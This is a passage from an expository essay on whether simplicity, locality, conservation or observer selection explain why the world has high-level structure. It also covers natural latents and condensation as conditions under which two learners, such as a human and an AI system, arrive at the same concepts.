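This explanation works at every scale only if locality survives coarse-graining. Lin and colleagues note that when physicists group spins into blocks, the blocks interact almost entirely with their nearest neighbours. *Why and When Can Deep -- but Not Shallow -- Networks Avoid the Curse of Dimensionality* (2016) discusses whether this follows from the Hamiltonians of physics, and reports Tegmark's answer that it does if the Hamiltonian is local. The thesis *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) treats locality and the building of larger structures from smaller ones as the two key principles behind deep learning.

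But Lin and colleagues warn that a simple distribution usually becomes complicated if we discard some of its variables or observe it through an arbitrary function. Real observers do both. A distribution with few parameters also needn't have stable high-level states. For example, a fair coin has one parameter, but its tosses contain no pattern to summarise.

### Is simplicity behind these features?

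The two kinds of explanation can be combined if simplicity favours laws with these features and the features then produce high-level structure. For example, an arbitrary law for a row of 64 cells, each black or white, is a table that gives the next row for each of the 2^64 possible rows, which takes about 10^21 bits. If each cell depends only on itself and its two neighbours, 512 bits are enough, and if every cell also follows the same rule, 8 bits are enough. Symmetry can also lead to conservation. By Noether's theorem, a system whose laws come from a Hamiltonian conserves energy if those laws stay the same over time. This requires continuous time, so the circuits in *Random Quantum Circuits* (2022), which run in separate steps, can't conserve energy.

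On the other reading, the features alone explain stable structure, whatever the length of the law. Short laws don't have to be local. A rule that updates cell i using cells 3i and 5i, wrapping around at the end of the row, takes only a few more bits to state than a local rule. Newton's law of gravity is also very short, and under it every mass acts instantly on every other mass at any distance. Planets still have stable orbits under this law because the effect of a planet's exact shape fades faster with distance than the effect of its total mass. At the distance of the Sun, the effect of the Earth's shape is hundreds of billions of times smaller than the effect of its mass. So this kind of structure doesn't require strict locality, as long as the influence of the details falls off quickly enough.

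To separate the two readings, we need cases where the length of the law and the features vary independently. Some simulations come close, such as Lenia, a cellular automaton in which each cell has a value between 0 and 1. In *Flow-Lenia*, Plantec, Hamon and colleagues (2025) changed it so that the values behave like amounts of matter, which can move between cells but can't appear or vanish. They ran both versions with the same 105 random sets of parameters, for 150 steps from a small patch. Most runs with conservation produced compact patterns that held together, while most patterns without it died out or spread across the grid.

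| System (all local) | Length of the law | Conserved total | High-level behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 30 | 8 bits | None as simple as a count of cells | No exact summary found |
| Rule 184 | 8 bits | Number of cars | Exact summary with three states |
| Lenia | Short | None | Mostly empty or exploding patterns |
| Flow-Lenia | Slightly longer | Mass | Mostly compact patterns |
| Random circuit | Very long | None | Disturbances scramble at a steady speed |
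| Random circuit with charge | Very long | Charge | Density of charge changes slowly |

The random circuits are the best evidence for the second reading. If the operations differ at every place and time, a million steps on 1,000 sites involve about 500 million random operations, which would take more than 10^10 bits to list, yet the charge still diffuses smoothly. A supporter of simplicity could answer that the operations are noise, and that the real law is the short instruction to choose them at random while conserving charge. The circuits show at least that a stable high-level quantity doesn't require a compressible history.

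Flow-Lenia is weaker evidence than it looks, because conservation guarantees part of the result: a pattern can't die out if matter can't vanish. Some of the compact patterns also move unpredictably, so a pattern can hold together without having a state that we can forecast. Conservation also isn't necessary for an exact summary, since Rule 128 has one but doesn't conserve its number of black cells.

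A cleaner test would draw random local laws in four groups, which differ in whether the law conserves a total and whether every cell follows the same short rule or each has its own. For each law, researchers could find the best 10-bit summary of a region and measure how well it predicts the region's surroundings 1,000 steps later. If simplicity has its own effect, summaries should predict better in worlds with one short rule, even when all the worlds compared have a conserved total. If only features such as conservation matter, the length of the law should make no difference between worlds that share those features. The circuits that Jonay and colleagues studied are tentative evidence for the second result, since repeating the same operations in every period makes the law much shorter but made the simplest circuit mix less reliably.

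Even if features such as locality and conservation were clearly shown to produce stable structure, we would still need to explain why our laws have them. Simplicity might be the reason, since symmetric laws are short. But rules that conserve matter aren't always shorter than rules that don't. Flow-Lenia conserves matter by adding instructions for moving it around to all the ingredients of Lenia's rule. A simplicity prior would therefore give more weight to Lenia, even though its patterns mostly die out or explode.

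## Whether simple worlds, or worlds with observers, should be expected

The compression argument needs the simplicity prior to get from "this history has a short description" to "this is the sort of history to expect". Some people treat the prior as a rule for reasoning, by which someone who knows little should consider simple possibilities more likely. Others treat it as a claim about reality, that simple worlds are more common or were more likely to come about. Ruthenis puts the argument in the second way, with some process that picks which mathematically possible histories become real, but expects that the argument could be translated into the first.

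Something gets lost in the translation. A rule for reasoning can make a structured world unsurprising, but it can't explain why there is one.

### The prior as a rule for reasoning

The best case for the rule is a guarantee about prediction. Suppose a process produces bits according to a law μ, which may involve chance but which some program can compute. Someone who doesn't know μ can predict with the algorithmic probability M(x), the probability that a universal computer prints a string beginning with x when coin tosses supply its program. For every string x,

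M(x) ≥ 2^(−K(μ)) × μ(x),

where K(μ) is the length of the shortest program for the law. If we measure bad predictions in bits, this predictor's total loss exceeds that of someone who knew the law by at most K(μ). For a 500-bit law the excess is at most 500 bits, whether the sequence has a thousand bits or a trillion, so the predictions must eventually become almost as good.

The law doesn't have to be simple, since the guarantee also holds for a law of a billion bits, with a larger bound. It requires only that every computable law get some weight, because if the true law has weight w, the predictor loses at most log(1/w) bits, however the weights were chosen. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) therefore questions how much the bias towards simplicity contributes, because the distinctive merit of these predictors is that they are reliable for every computable law. The guarantee also concerns what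 happens after many observations, so it doesn't help someone who has seen nothing yet decide what sort of world to expect.

### Claims that reality favours simple worlds

In *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*, Schmidhuber supposes that the history of our universe is drawn from a probability distribution that a finite program can approximate. By Bayes' rule, among the universes compatible with an observer's existence, the observer's chance of being in each one is proportional to its prior probability. If the shortest programs for the histories of two such universes are 1,000 and 1,100 bits long, the observer is roughly 2^100 times as likely to be in the first.

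Infinitely many worlds cannot all have the same positive probability, so any prior must favor some over others. Schmidhuber raises this objection to Tegmark's suggestion that all mathematical structures have equal weight. But Schmidhuber's result is about individual histories, and irregular histories can still have a large combined probability, as the coin-toss strings did. He concedes that, under one of the priors he considers, the combined probability of the most complex universes does not vanish, so an observer has some chance of living in one.

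Schmidhuber himself favours the speed prior, under which true randomness can't occur. The moment a neutron decays, for example, would have to come from a short, fast program that nobody has found. Ruthenis's repair of the compression argument would then fail, because it depends on a steady supply of information that no short program could generate.

In *The Mathematical Universe* (2007), Tegmark proposes that every mathematical structure exists physically, or at least every structure that halting computations can define. If these structures need weights, he suggests giving a structure with an n-bit description a weight of 2^(−n). He estimates that describing what we observe might take 10^100 bits. An infinite space in which every initial condition occurs somewhere might take 1,000 bits, and a larger collection in which the physical constants also vary might take 100. The collection of all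 structures takes no bits, because its description doesn't have to specify which structures are included.

Taken literally, simplicity favours the existence of every world, including all the disordered ones, so it can't also explain why we see an orderly one. To explain that, Tegmark has to appeal to observers, who should expect to find themselves in a fairly typical world among those that contain observers. Working out which worlds are typical again requires assigning weights to them, which Tegmark calls an unsolved problem.

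DeDeo (2020) proposes in *Mutual Explainability, or, a Comedy in Computerland* that Kolmogorov complexity itself has effects in the physical world. He thinks this predicts that things that correlate with each other also tend to explain each other.

### Simple in which language?

Every version of the prior depends on the language in which the descriptions are written. Pruss (2026), in *Algorithmic priors and human nature*, imagines a language in which only fairies have short descriptions. Someone who used this language would start out almost certain that the world contained fairies and little else. Ideally the language would have a word for each of nature's real divisions, but we don't know what those are, and finding out is much of the purpose of science. Tegmark has the same worry about his weights and knows of no obvious choice of encoding.

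The usual reply is that the choice stops mattering as evidence accumulates. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) argues that it affects predictions only for short sequences, and that we can lengthen these by putting our existing knowledge first. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) answers that the priors guaranteed to converge in this way are uncomputable, so no scientist or machine can use them, and that switching to computable priors means giving up universal convergence.

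Even if the reply works for prediction, it doesn't work here. We are asking which worlds to expect before seeing any of them, so we have no long sequence of observations to make the choice of language unimportant. Supplying scientific knowledge first would be circular, because that knowledge already includes the fact that the world has temperatures and species.

Pruss suggests choosing a language that suits human beings as communicators, and defends this partly by appealing to a God who loves the truth. Even if this choice works for everyday reasoning, it would make the explanation of high-level structure circular. Worlds with cats would have short descriptions because we had picked a language made for describing them, in which "cat" is a short word.

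Michael Timothy Bennett (2024), in *Is Complexity an Illusion?*, argues that simplicity isn't what makes simple theories successful. In his formalism, a statement is a list of facts from some vocabulary, and its complexity is the length of the list. If the vocabulary includes every possible fact, one entry can replace any list, so all statements are equally simple. With a limited vocabulary, lengths differ depending on which facts have their own word. In English, "the lamp is on" is shorter than "the lamp is on and the door is shut", and it commits us to less. But a different vocabulary could have one word for the second statement and need two for the first.

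Michael Timothy Bennett argues that a rule carries over to new cases because it is weak, meaning that it rules out no more than it has to. In earlier experiments, picking the weakest rule that fitted the examples improved the rate of successful generalization by 110 to 500 per cent over picking the simplest. On his account, simple rules do well in practice because weak rules tend to be short in useful vocabularies. His proof assumes that all tasks are equally likely, which is itself a strong assumption about the world. It also concerns the rules a learner might adopt, so it doesn't settle which worlds to expect. But his account does weaken one common argument for thinking the world is simple, since the success of simple theories may reflect our choice of vocabulary.

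### A lawful world from an observer's own states

*Law without law*, by the physicist Markus Müller, tries to derive a world without assuming one. At each moment, a finite string of bits completely describes an observer's state, including memories and everything else the observer's nervous system registers. The next state is the same string with one more bit. If the current string is x, the chance that the next bit is b is M(xb)/M(x), with a correction that makes the two chances add up to 1. Müller means these as objective chances that don't depend on what the observer believes. Because M depends on the choice of universal computer, he counts something as a prediction only if it holds for every such computer.

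Regularities then tend to persist. If an observer's first n bits are all 1s, the chance that the next is a 0 is roughly 1/n for most n. Müller's main theorem extends this to probabilistic laws. For any computable law μ, with probability at least 2^(−K(μ)), the chances of the observer's next bits converge to those given by μ.

The program for μ might compute a whole universe and read off the observer's bits from one small part of it. The observer can then best predict the next bit by modeling that universe, so it will seem to the observer that there is an external world with simple laws. Tracing the computation backwards leads to a simple starting state, which Müller compares to the Big Bang.

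Agreement between observers needs a separate proof. Suppose Alice sees Bob in her apparent world. The probabilities of what Bob will experience next depend on his string, while the probabilities of what Alice will see happen to him depend on her world. Müller proves that the two sets of probabilities converge as Bob's string grows, provided that Bob never forgets anything and never stops receiving new bits in Alice's world. They are already close once Bob's state is much more complex than the law that governs him there.

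These results are striking given how little they assume, but they yield only laws, not high-level structure. Fair coin tossing is also a computable law, with one of the shortest programs. If that program takes 20 bits, an observer who starts from nothing has at least about a one-in-a-million chance of receiving noise forever. A law that produces galaxies and cats surely takes longer to state, so its guaranteed minimum chance is lower. Someone who already has a lifetime of orderly memories can expect the order to continue, but that takes the order as given. Müller also doesn't know whether the chances are certain to converge to some computable law.

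In *Realism about the external world* (McQueen and Müller, 2026), the philosopher Kelvin McQueen questions whether Müller's theory makes sense. He asks what its probabilities are about. If a self jumps from state to state, it is something beyond those states, and the friend we are talking to might not have one. If a self is just a chain of connected states, the connections normally come from a physical world, which the theory has removed. Müller replies that quantum theory also works without any agreement on what its probabilities are about. The comparison is limited because other people can check quantum predictions, while many of Müller's predictions concern what a single observer will experience, which nobody else could verify.

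A Boltzmann brain is a brain that random fluctuations assemble for a moment, complete with false memories. In a universe that lasts long enough, such brains could vastly outnumber ordinary ones. If they do, and we count every brain equally, each of us is probably a Boltzmann brain. *Algorithmic idealism* (2024) rejects this way of counting. It holds that you are your state, not any of the brains that realise it, and that what happens next is whatever universal induction would predict, however many copies exist.

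### Agents that discard detail

Ruthenis's first observer argument depends on this sort of counting. Most agents we know of notice only coarse features of their surroundings and soon forget most of what they notice. Two such agents in slightly different histories diverge when they perceive a detail that differs, and become the same again once they forget it. Each coarse agent therefore corresponds to many low-level histories, and its weight is the sum of theirs. Such agents can function only where high-level laws hold, so Ruthenis concludes that observers should expect a well-abstracting world.

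For example, suppose an agent receives a 10-bit reading at each of 100 moments and keeps 2 bits of each. Its record fits 2^800 different streams of readings, while the record of an agent that kept all 10 bits would fit only one. If all streams have equal weight, the agent that keeps 2 bits gets 2^800 times as much weight as the one that keeps all 10.

But there are also 2^800 times as many possible precise agents, so the two kinds have the same total weight. Grouping histories doesn't add weight to them. The argument shows that a particular coarse agent outweighs a particular precise one, but what an observer should expect depends on the totals.

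Part of the argument holds without any weights. People forget nearly everything they see and still find their way around, so there must be high-level laws at roughly their scale. The inference is sound, but its premise is the success we wanted to explain.

One of Ruthenis's readers rejected the argument because they generally distrust reasoning from the existence of observers. There are good grounds for this distrust. Counting brains and following Müller's rule give opposite answers about Boltzmann brains, and as McQueen and Müller point out, we couldn't learn what probability to assign from any experiment that others could check. Müller's model can't settle the case of coarse agents either, because its observers never forget anything.

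### Agents that have to survive

The second observer argument relies less on counting. An agent is much smaller than the world it lives in, so it can't store a full description of its surroundings. A brain that held 10^15 bits could store less than a ten-billionth of the full description of a four-litre box of air. Ruthenis argues that if no much shorter description helped to predict what happens next, no agent could plan, and none would last. Any observer must then live in a world that a small agent can model approximately.

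This seems right but incomplete, and it helps explain what the simplicity prior can't explain alone. A world in which nothing happens has a very short description, and the prior also gives a fair amount of weight to noise. Agents seem unlikely to survive in either. The counting problem partly remains, because an endless stream of noise would contain a few long-lived agents by chance.

The conclusion is weaker than it sounds, though. The reader who distrusted reasoning from the existence of observers also doubted that anyone could prove that agents can't survive in a world with incompressible low-level dynamics. Taken literally, that claim is probably false. The molecules in a room produce new information at an enormous rate, yet people can live there. An agent needs to be able to predict some useful summary of the world, but the rest can be arbitrarily disordered.

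The same reader questioned the inference that an agent that survives must have a model of its environment. Ruthenis's argument draws on Wentworth's Gooder Regulator theorem, under which an agent that must be ready for any possible task has to keep the information that a model of its environment would contain. But real agents face a narrow range of tasks. A bacterium that swims towards sugar, for example, needs to do little more than compare the concentration now with the concentration a few seconds ago.

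An observer also needs that regularity only where and while it lives. Life on Earth has required about four billion years of tolerable conditions on one planet. Astronomers find that hydrogen in distant galaxies absorbs light in the same pattern as hydrogen here, which life on Earth hasn't required. Simple laws that hold everywhere would explain this match better than survival, which wouldn't explain it at all. Past survival also gives no reason to think that the regularities will last beyond today.

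*And the math will set you free* (2015) makes a broader objection to Tegmark's use of observers. Tegmark notes, for instance, that planetary orbits would be unstable if space had a different number of dimensions, but this compares our world only with slight variations on it. If minds are computations, they could exist in any world that can run them, so our existence would show only that our world can run computations of that kind. Rule 110 can carry out any computation, so in principle some starting row would contain a mind, in a world with no planets and perhaps nothing we would recognise as an object. The patterns such a mind relied on need not resemble human concepts.

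### Trust based on a track record

The reader who raised the main objection to the compression argument preferred to justify simple rules without a prior over worlds. We can trust a simple rule because it has worked often, and because there are too few simple rules for one to have fitted so many cases by luck.

Statistical learning theory makes this precise. Suppose we fix a language for rules in advance and test them on m cases drawn independently from the same source. With probability at least 1 − δ, every rule's error rate on new cases differs from its error rate so far by at most

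√((L ln 2 + ln(2/δ)) / 2m),

where L is the length of the rule in bits. With 10,000 cases and δ = 0.01, a 100-bit rule will do about as well in future as it has so far, to within 6 percentage points. For a 10,000-bit rule the margin is 59 points, which is no use to anyone.

Such guarantees don't assume that the truth is simple. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) uses them to give a qualified justification for preferring simplicity, and a 2026 sequel of the same title extends it to methods that give up some accuracy on past data for simplicity. The choice of language is also a smaller problem here than it was for worlds. In Pruss's fairy language the bound still holds, but the rules that work would be so long that we could learn little about them from a reasonable number of cases.

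However, the guarantee is about reliability, and a reliable rule may not be the true one. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) points out that the best-known result in this area, from Blumer and colleagues' paper "Occam's Razor", doesn't imply that we should prefer the simpler of two hypotheses that fit the data equally well.

The larger weakness of this justification is that it assumes independent cases. Ten thousand temperature readings taken a second apart in the same room are closer to one case than to ten thousand. The reader who proposed the justification also disliked this assumption and hoped for a weaker one that would still support rules of thumb with a good record, but didn't have one. The justification can't be applied to whole worlds, because we have seen only one. A track record can justify relying on chemistry or the gas laws, which we have tested in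 many separate places, but it gives us no reason to have expected a world with such rules.

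## When two learners must arrive at the same concepts

Two learners can find equally short descriptions of the same world, make identical predictions and still divide the world into different concepts. For example, one learner can describe the 1,000 variables that have 6 bits in common and 4 independent bits each by recording the common bits once and then each variable's independent bits, which takes 6 + 4,000 = 4,006 bits. Another can record the first variable in full and then only the independent bits of the other 999, which takes 10 + 3,996 = 4,006 bits. Only the first learner has a separate record of what the variables share.

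Kolmogorov complexity measures only the length of a program, not how it is organised, so it gives no reason to prefer one learner over the other. Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, writes in *Condensation* (2025) that the shortest program for some data could be an unreadable mess, though many people imagine something like a beautiful scientific theory. So even if simplicity explained why the world has high-level structure, an AI system and a human might not pick out the same structure. To guarantee that they do, we need conditions on their summaries of the data.

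### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell state two such conditions for a summary of several parts of the world. Mediation requires the parts to be independent given the summary, so someone who knows the summary learns nothing more about one part from another. Redundancy requires each part alone to be enough to work out the summary. A natural latent is a summary that meets both conditions.

In the example, the 6 common bits are a natural latent over the 1,000 variables. The first variable meets only the mediation condition. Given its 10 bits, the other variables are independent, but none of them reveals the first variable's 4 independent bits. One common bit alone meets only the redundancy condition. Every variable reveals it, but the variables still have 5 other bits in common.

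The central theorem is that any mediating summary determines any redundant one. Suppose M mediates between X1 and X2, and R can be computed from either one, so R = f(X1) = g(X2). The proof takes three steps.

1. Fix a value of M. Given that value, X1 and X2 are independent, so f(X1) and g(X2) are independent too.
2. Let p be the probability that R takes some particular value. The probability that f(X1) and g(X2) both take it is p², because they are independent. It is also p, because they are always equal.
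3. Since p = p², p is 0 or 1. R therefore has only one possible value once M is fixed, which means that M determines R.

A natural latent is both mediating and redundant, so two natural latents over the same parts determine each other. The guarantee also covers a learner who uses some other mediating summary. In the example, the second learner's record of the first variable contains the 6 common bits and 4 others that the first learner stores elsewhere.

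No weaker condition gives this guarantee. X1 is a mediating summary, because once X1 is known, X2 adds no information about it. The same is true of X2, with the roles reversed. So if one learner's summary must be recoverable from every mediating summary that another learner might use, it must be recoverable from X1 alone and from X2 alone, which is the redundancy condition.

### How good the approximation is

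Few real summaries meet the conditions exactly, so the theorem would be of little use if small errors ruined it. They don't. For two parts,

H(R|M) ≤ I(X1;X2|M) + H(R|X1) + H(R|X2).

The left side is the uncertainty about R that remains when M is known. On the right, the first term is the information the parts still share given M, and each of the other two is the uncertainty about R that remains after seeing one part.

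Wentworth and Lorell calculate the error for a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Someone flips it 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and then flips it another 1,000 times. The two batches are independent given the bias, so the bias mediates exactly. The second batch nearly always shows which side came up more often in the first, leaving an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits. Most of this uncertainty comes from coins with a bias within about 0.03 of one half, where either side could easily have come up more often.

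Their general bound includes this error twice and implies that the bias determines the winner to within about 0.12 bits. But the first batch determines its own winner with no error, so the inequality above gives 0.058 bits. Calculating the uncertainty directly gives about 0.04 bits.

The winning side is not a natural latent, because the batches share about 3.9 bits of information and the winning side accounts for less than one bit. A finer summary accounts for more of this information, but different batches then give different values for the summary more often.

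Gases do much better. Two one-cubic-millimetre samples of air from different places in a box at equilibrium each contain about 2.5 × 10^16 molecules. If the temperature is known only to lie within a range of 100 kelvins, the molecules' speeds in either sample are enough to estimate it to within about two millionths of a kelvin. Collisions scramble everything else, so if the samples are far enough apart, their detailed states are almost independent given the temperature.

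| Parts | Summary | Bits the parts share | Uncertainty after seeing the other part | Bits still shared given the summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two batches of 1,000 flips | Winning side | 3.9 | 0.06 | 2.9 |
| Two batches of 1,000 flips | Share of heads, to the nearest tenth | 3.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Two cubic millimetres of air | Temperature, to the nearest 0.00001 K | 23 | 0.6 | 0.7 |

Rounding always leaves some error, but for the gas it is small compared with the 23 bits that the samples share.

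Whether redundancy holds also depends on how the data is divided into parts. A single flip reveals very little about the coin's bias, so redundancy fails if each flip counts as a separate part. Wentworth and Lorell recommend treating 1,000 rolls of a die as two batches of 500, partly because their error bound grows with the number of parts.

The parts can also be moments in time. For the magnetic grain with a 40 kT barrier, direction is a good natural latent between the grain's state now and its state in a week. The later state leaves only about 0.03 bits of uncertainty about the present direction, and heat erases nearly all other information about the present state within nanoseconds. For intervals like this one, a stable high-level state is a natural latent between earlier and later low-level states.

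### Natural latents for programs

These definitions rely on probabilities, but the argument from simplicity concerns the shortest description of one particular world. In *A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar* (2024), Wentworth and Lorell prove a version for individual strings. In their story, a customer points at an unfamiliar drink and orders "one of those". Both the customer and the bartender are ideal compressors. If the customer classified drinks by colour and the bartender by alcohol content, the customer might ask for a blue drink and get a pink one.

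Suppose eight glasses hold the same drink, and each glass is described by a million bits. Of these, 10,000 bits specify the kind of drink and are the same for every glass, while the other 990,000 record incompressible details, such as the position of each bubble. The shortest description of all eight glasses takes about 10,000 + 8 × 990,000 = 7,930,000 bits.

In this version, a common string satisfies mediation if it and one private string per glass together describe all the glasses in nearly the fewest possible bits. It satisfies redundancy if, for each glass, it and a private string describe that glass in nearly the fewest possible bits. The 10,000 bits satisfy both conditions. If the customer and the bartender each find a string that satisfies both, a short program can compute either string from the other. The program's length depends on how far the descriptions are from the shortest possible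 and on terms that grow only with the logarithm of the descriptions' lengths. For strings of 10,000 bits, the program should be fairly short.

The theorem assumes that both learners use the same universal computer. If they don't, the error also includes the length of an interpreter. The theorem also assumes that the learners have already divided the scene into the same individual drinks, which Wentworth and Lorell call their most egregious simplification.

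When a bar serves several kinds of drink, the learners must also look for a way to sort the glasses into groups, so that each group has its own natural latent and different groups share no information. If such a sorting exists, it is unique, because any two glasses that share information must go in the same group. But beer and wine share a lot of information, since both are liquids and come in glasses. The learners can separate them only if these facts are already part of their common background knowledge. Wentworth and Lorell's best guess is that this background is mostly organised by natural latents, but the theorem doesn't show how the learners came to share it.

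The main objection to the compression argument also applies here, because the result uses K. Suppose a 500-bit program generates a world's whole history, and the shortest description of any large record from that world is this program plus the record's place and time. The program is then the natural latent over the records. Two ideal compressors would agree about the laws and the initial state, but temperature would be only one of countless quantities they could calculate from that information. A learner who can't run the program may still need temperature, but K ignores running time, so it doesn't capture this need. One published review of the post asks whether the result holds for versions of K that a computer can calculate efficiently.

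### A short rule without a natural latent

Even a very simple relation between the parts of a world doesn't guarantee a natural latent. Let X1 and X2 be independent fair coin tosses, recorded as 0 or 1, and let X3 = X1 XOR X2, which is 1 if exactly one of X1 and X2 is 1.

A redundant summary of the three bits would have to be a function of X1 and also a function of X2. Since X1 and X2 are independent, the summary would be independent of itself, so it must be a constant, by the same argument as before. A constant can't mediate between the bits, because X1 and X2 together determine X3, so there is no natural latent over the three.

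There isn't a good approximate summary either. If each bit alone reveals a summary to within ε bits, the summary's total entropy is at most 2ε, and it can account for at most 4ε of the one bit of dependence among the three variables. For ε = 0.1, at least 0.6 bits remain unexplained.

We can make the example as compressible as we like by lengthening the strings. Let X1 and X2 be strings of a million coin tosses, and let X3 be their bitwise XOR. Recording the three strings separately takes three million bits, but recording two of them and the rule takes about two million. A simplicity prior therefore gives this arrangement about 2^1,000,000 times the weight of three unrelated strings, but the learners still have no summary to agree on. One might store X1 and X2, while another stores X1 and X3. Each can calculate the other's strings, but their stored variables don't match.

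XOR can also be the law of nature in a toy world. In rule 90, each new cell is the XOR of its two neighbours in the row before. If coin tosses set the first row, any new cell and the two old cells that determine it are three bits with no natural latent.

The result depends on how we divide the world into parts. If we treat X1 and X2 together as one part and X3 as the other, X3 is a natural latent between them, because we can recover X3 from either part and the parts share no other information.

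### Condensation

Natural latents concern information that every part reveals, but much high-level structure belongs to only some parts of the world. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation (2025) covers such structure. Demski explains it with an information desk where clerks answer questions from notebooks. Each notebook has tags for the questions it helps answer. A visitor may ask several questions at once, and the clerk must fetch every notebook with any of those tags. The aim is to fetch as little text as possible for every set of questions.

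For the 1,000 variables, each question asks for the value of one variable. The two equally short descriptions now get different results.

| How the information is filed | Total bits | Bits fetched for variable 2 | Bits fetched for variables 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every variable in full | 10,000 | 10 | 20 |
| Common bits once, then the independent bits | 4,006 | 10 | 14 |
| Variable 1 in full, then the independent bits of the others | 4,006 | 14 | 18 |

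Compression favours the last two methods equally, while condensation favours only the one that stores the common bits separately. In *Condensation and relevance* (2026), Demski says that compression mashes all the information together, but condensation sorts it into droplets, so that a small part is enough to answer a typical question.

In the probabilistic theory, the notebooks are variables and entropy replaces the amount of text. The conditioned score for a set of questions A is

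score(A) = Σ H(notebook | notebooks with all of its tags and more),

where the sum covers every notebook that has a tag in A. The entropies are conditional because the clerk always fetches the more general notebooks along with the specific ones. A notebook on fluid mechanics, for instance, need not explain differential equations if the clerk will also have the notebook on those. The score can't be lower than the joint entropy of the answers. If it equals that entropy for every set of questions, the condensation is perfect.

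Eisenstat proved that a condensation is perfect exactly when two conditions hold. Each notebook's contents must be recoverable from any single answer it contributes to, and notebooks may depend on one another only through the more general notebooks they share. These conditions resemble redundancy and mediation, but they apply at every level at once.

Suppose again that the 1,000 variables form 10 groups of 100, and that each variable contains 2 bits shared by all 1,000, 4 shared within its group and 4 independent bits of its own. No natural latent exists over all 1,000, because every variable reveals only the 2 common bits, and members of a group still share 4 more bits once those are known. A perfect condensation does exist, with one notebook for everything, one for each group and one for each variable. This is much closer to the layered world that Ruthenis describes than a single natural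 latent is.

Eisenstat's agreement theorem says that if two learners perfectly condense the same answers, then for any set of questions, the notebooks tagged with at least all of those questions together contain the same information for both learners. Individual notebooks can still differ, because one learner's specific notebook may repeat information already in a more general one.

A natural latent is the simplest case. If we put the latent in a notebook with every tag and give each part a notebook for its own details, the result is a perfect condensation. Conversely, a perfect condensation gives a natural latent over a set of parts if no notebook holds information that only some of them share.

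Many systems have no perfect condensation, and Demski warns that some don't even have an approximate one, because interaction information can be negative, meaning that two variables can share more information once a third is known. In the standard example, XOR, X1 and X2 share nothing until X3 is known, and then they share a full bit. If we file the three bits separately, we fetch one bit too many when asked for all of them. If we file only X1 and X2, and tag both with X3 as well, we fetch one bit too many when asked for X3 alone. Leaving out X1 or X2 instead causes the same problem for the omitted bit. Each of these four filing systems fetches one extra bit for one request, so two learners have no reason to choose the same one.

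Perfect condensation is also too strict for many systems that have useful concepts, since a single observation rarely reveals a whole concept. Eisenstat (2026), in *Research directions in condensation*, therefore defines an "almost perfect" version, in which it takes a sufficiently large group of observations to recover each notebook. In one example, each observation is the sum of rolls of two biased dice, and it takes many sums to reveal the bias of a die. Eisenstat describes agreement theorems for this version but has not yet published the proofs, and wants less artificial examples.

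In one open case, two learners summarise the same 1,024-step random walk by recording the walker's position at a few steps and then adding positions in between. If one records step 512 first and the other records step 400, their summaries don't correspond one to one. But someone who knows the positions at steps 384 and 416 can estimate the position at step 400 to within about 3 places, compared with about 20 for someone who knows only the starting position. A few of one learner's variables therefore nearly determine each of the other's. Eisenstat asks whether something similar holds for an Ising model near its critical point, where islands of aligned spins occur at every scale and physicists can group the spins into blocks in different ways. If it does, two learners could translate between their concepts even if those concepts differed.

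The theory also assumes that a mind uses information in an unusual way. If visitors asked only one question at a time, it would be most efficient to write a separate answer to each, and there would be no reason to file shared information separately. Demski finds it hard to justify the rules about combined questions and tags except by the results they produce, and notes that the theory doesn't account for how much computation is needed.

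### What the theorems leave undetermined

Jenner, Lang and Chan criticised Wentworth's earlier results for relying on infinite limits. The newer theorem on natural latents largely resolves this problem because it gives explicit error bounds for systems with as few as two parts. Their other main objections still apply.

Whether two parts of the world have a useful natural latent can depend on how we choose the variables. Take three independent bits, A, B and C. If one part is the pair A and B, and the other is the pair A and C, then A is a natural latent. If the parts are instead A and the pair B and C, they are independent and have only a trivial summary. Wentworth replied that locality gives a strongly preferred way to divide the world. He argued that it makes no sense to mix the states of five distant regions into one variable, and that relabelling the states inside a region changes nothing.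 Jenner wasn't convinced, because physicists often describe many particles by their centre of mass and each particle's distance from it. That is a reasonable choice of variables, although the centre of mass depends on every particle. Locality seems to help most where the parts are separate regions, as in the gas, and much less for species or economies.

They also objected that the results don't specify how a mind encodes its summaries, and Wentworth agreed. Suppose one learner stores the temperature and another stores an encrypted version of it. Each version determines the other, so the theorem holds, but nobody without the key could feasibly read the encrypted one. Using K doesn't solve this. A short program with the key built in can decrypt the temperature, but finding that program might mean trying every possible key, which could take longer than the age of the universe. Anyone who wants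 to read the concepts inside an AI system needs a feasible way to find the translation, and the theorem guarantees only that one exists.

A natural latent can also contain several concepts without separating them. For example, every small patch of a spinning gear reveals both the gear's temperature and its rotation speed. One learner might store temperature and speed, while another stores temperature and the product of temperature and speed. Both have the same natural latent, but they divide it into different concepts. Condensation can separate temperature from speed if some observations depend on only one of them, as a thermometer reading does.

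Some familiar concepts don't fit the definition. One reader of the review by Jenner and colleagues asked about the number three. A rug, a sweater and a bottle on the floor are three objects, but nobody could work out the number from the rug alone.

### Do goals determine concepts?

Alfred Harwood (2024) argues in *Abstractions are not Natural* that two minds share concepts almost entirely because the minds are similar. A system with a black-and-white camera won't form the concept of blue. Someone who has never seen a laptop has no concept of one. A system with unlimited memory may not need concepts that a smaller system relies on.

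In one of Harwood's examples, an agent moves a cursor around a 6-by-6 grid of pixels and can switch each pixel between black and white. If it scores points for black pixels in the top half and white ones in the bottom half, a short program for the task will distinguish the two halves. If it scores points for a black square in the middle and a white rim, a short program will distinguish the middle from the rim instead. Agents with these two goals see the same grid and have the same limits on program length, but they form different concepts.

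This doesn't contradict the theorems, because the grid starts in a random configuration. If the pixels are independent, they share no information, so there is no natural latent for the agents to agree on. Only the scoring rule gives them a reason to group pixels. The example does show that agents can have useful concepts that aren't natural latents, and nothing guarantees that they will agree on those.

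Wentworth agrees that two systems need to live in mostly the same environment to arrive at the same concepts, but not that they need similar senses or goals. Humans can't see infrared light or radio waves, yet both became useful concepts as human capabilities grew. A narrow or weak system may use only some of the natural concepts, and similar senses and goals make two such systems more likely to use the same ones. A sufficiently general system should be able to learn nearly all of them when it needs to. Harwood points out that humans took years of study to understand honeybee dances, and did so only because some people wanted to, but Wentworth's view requires only that humans were able to.

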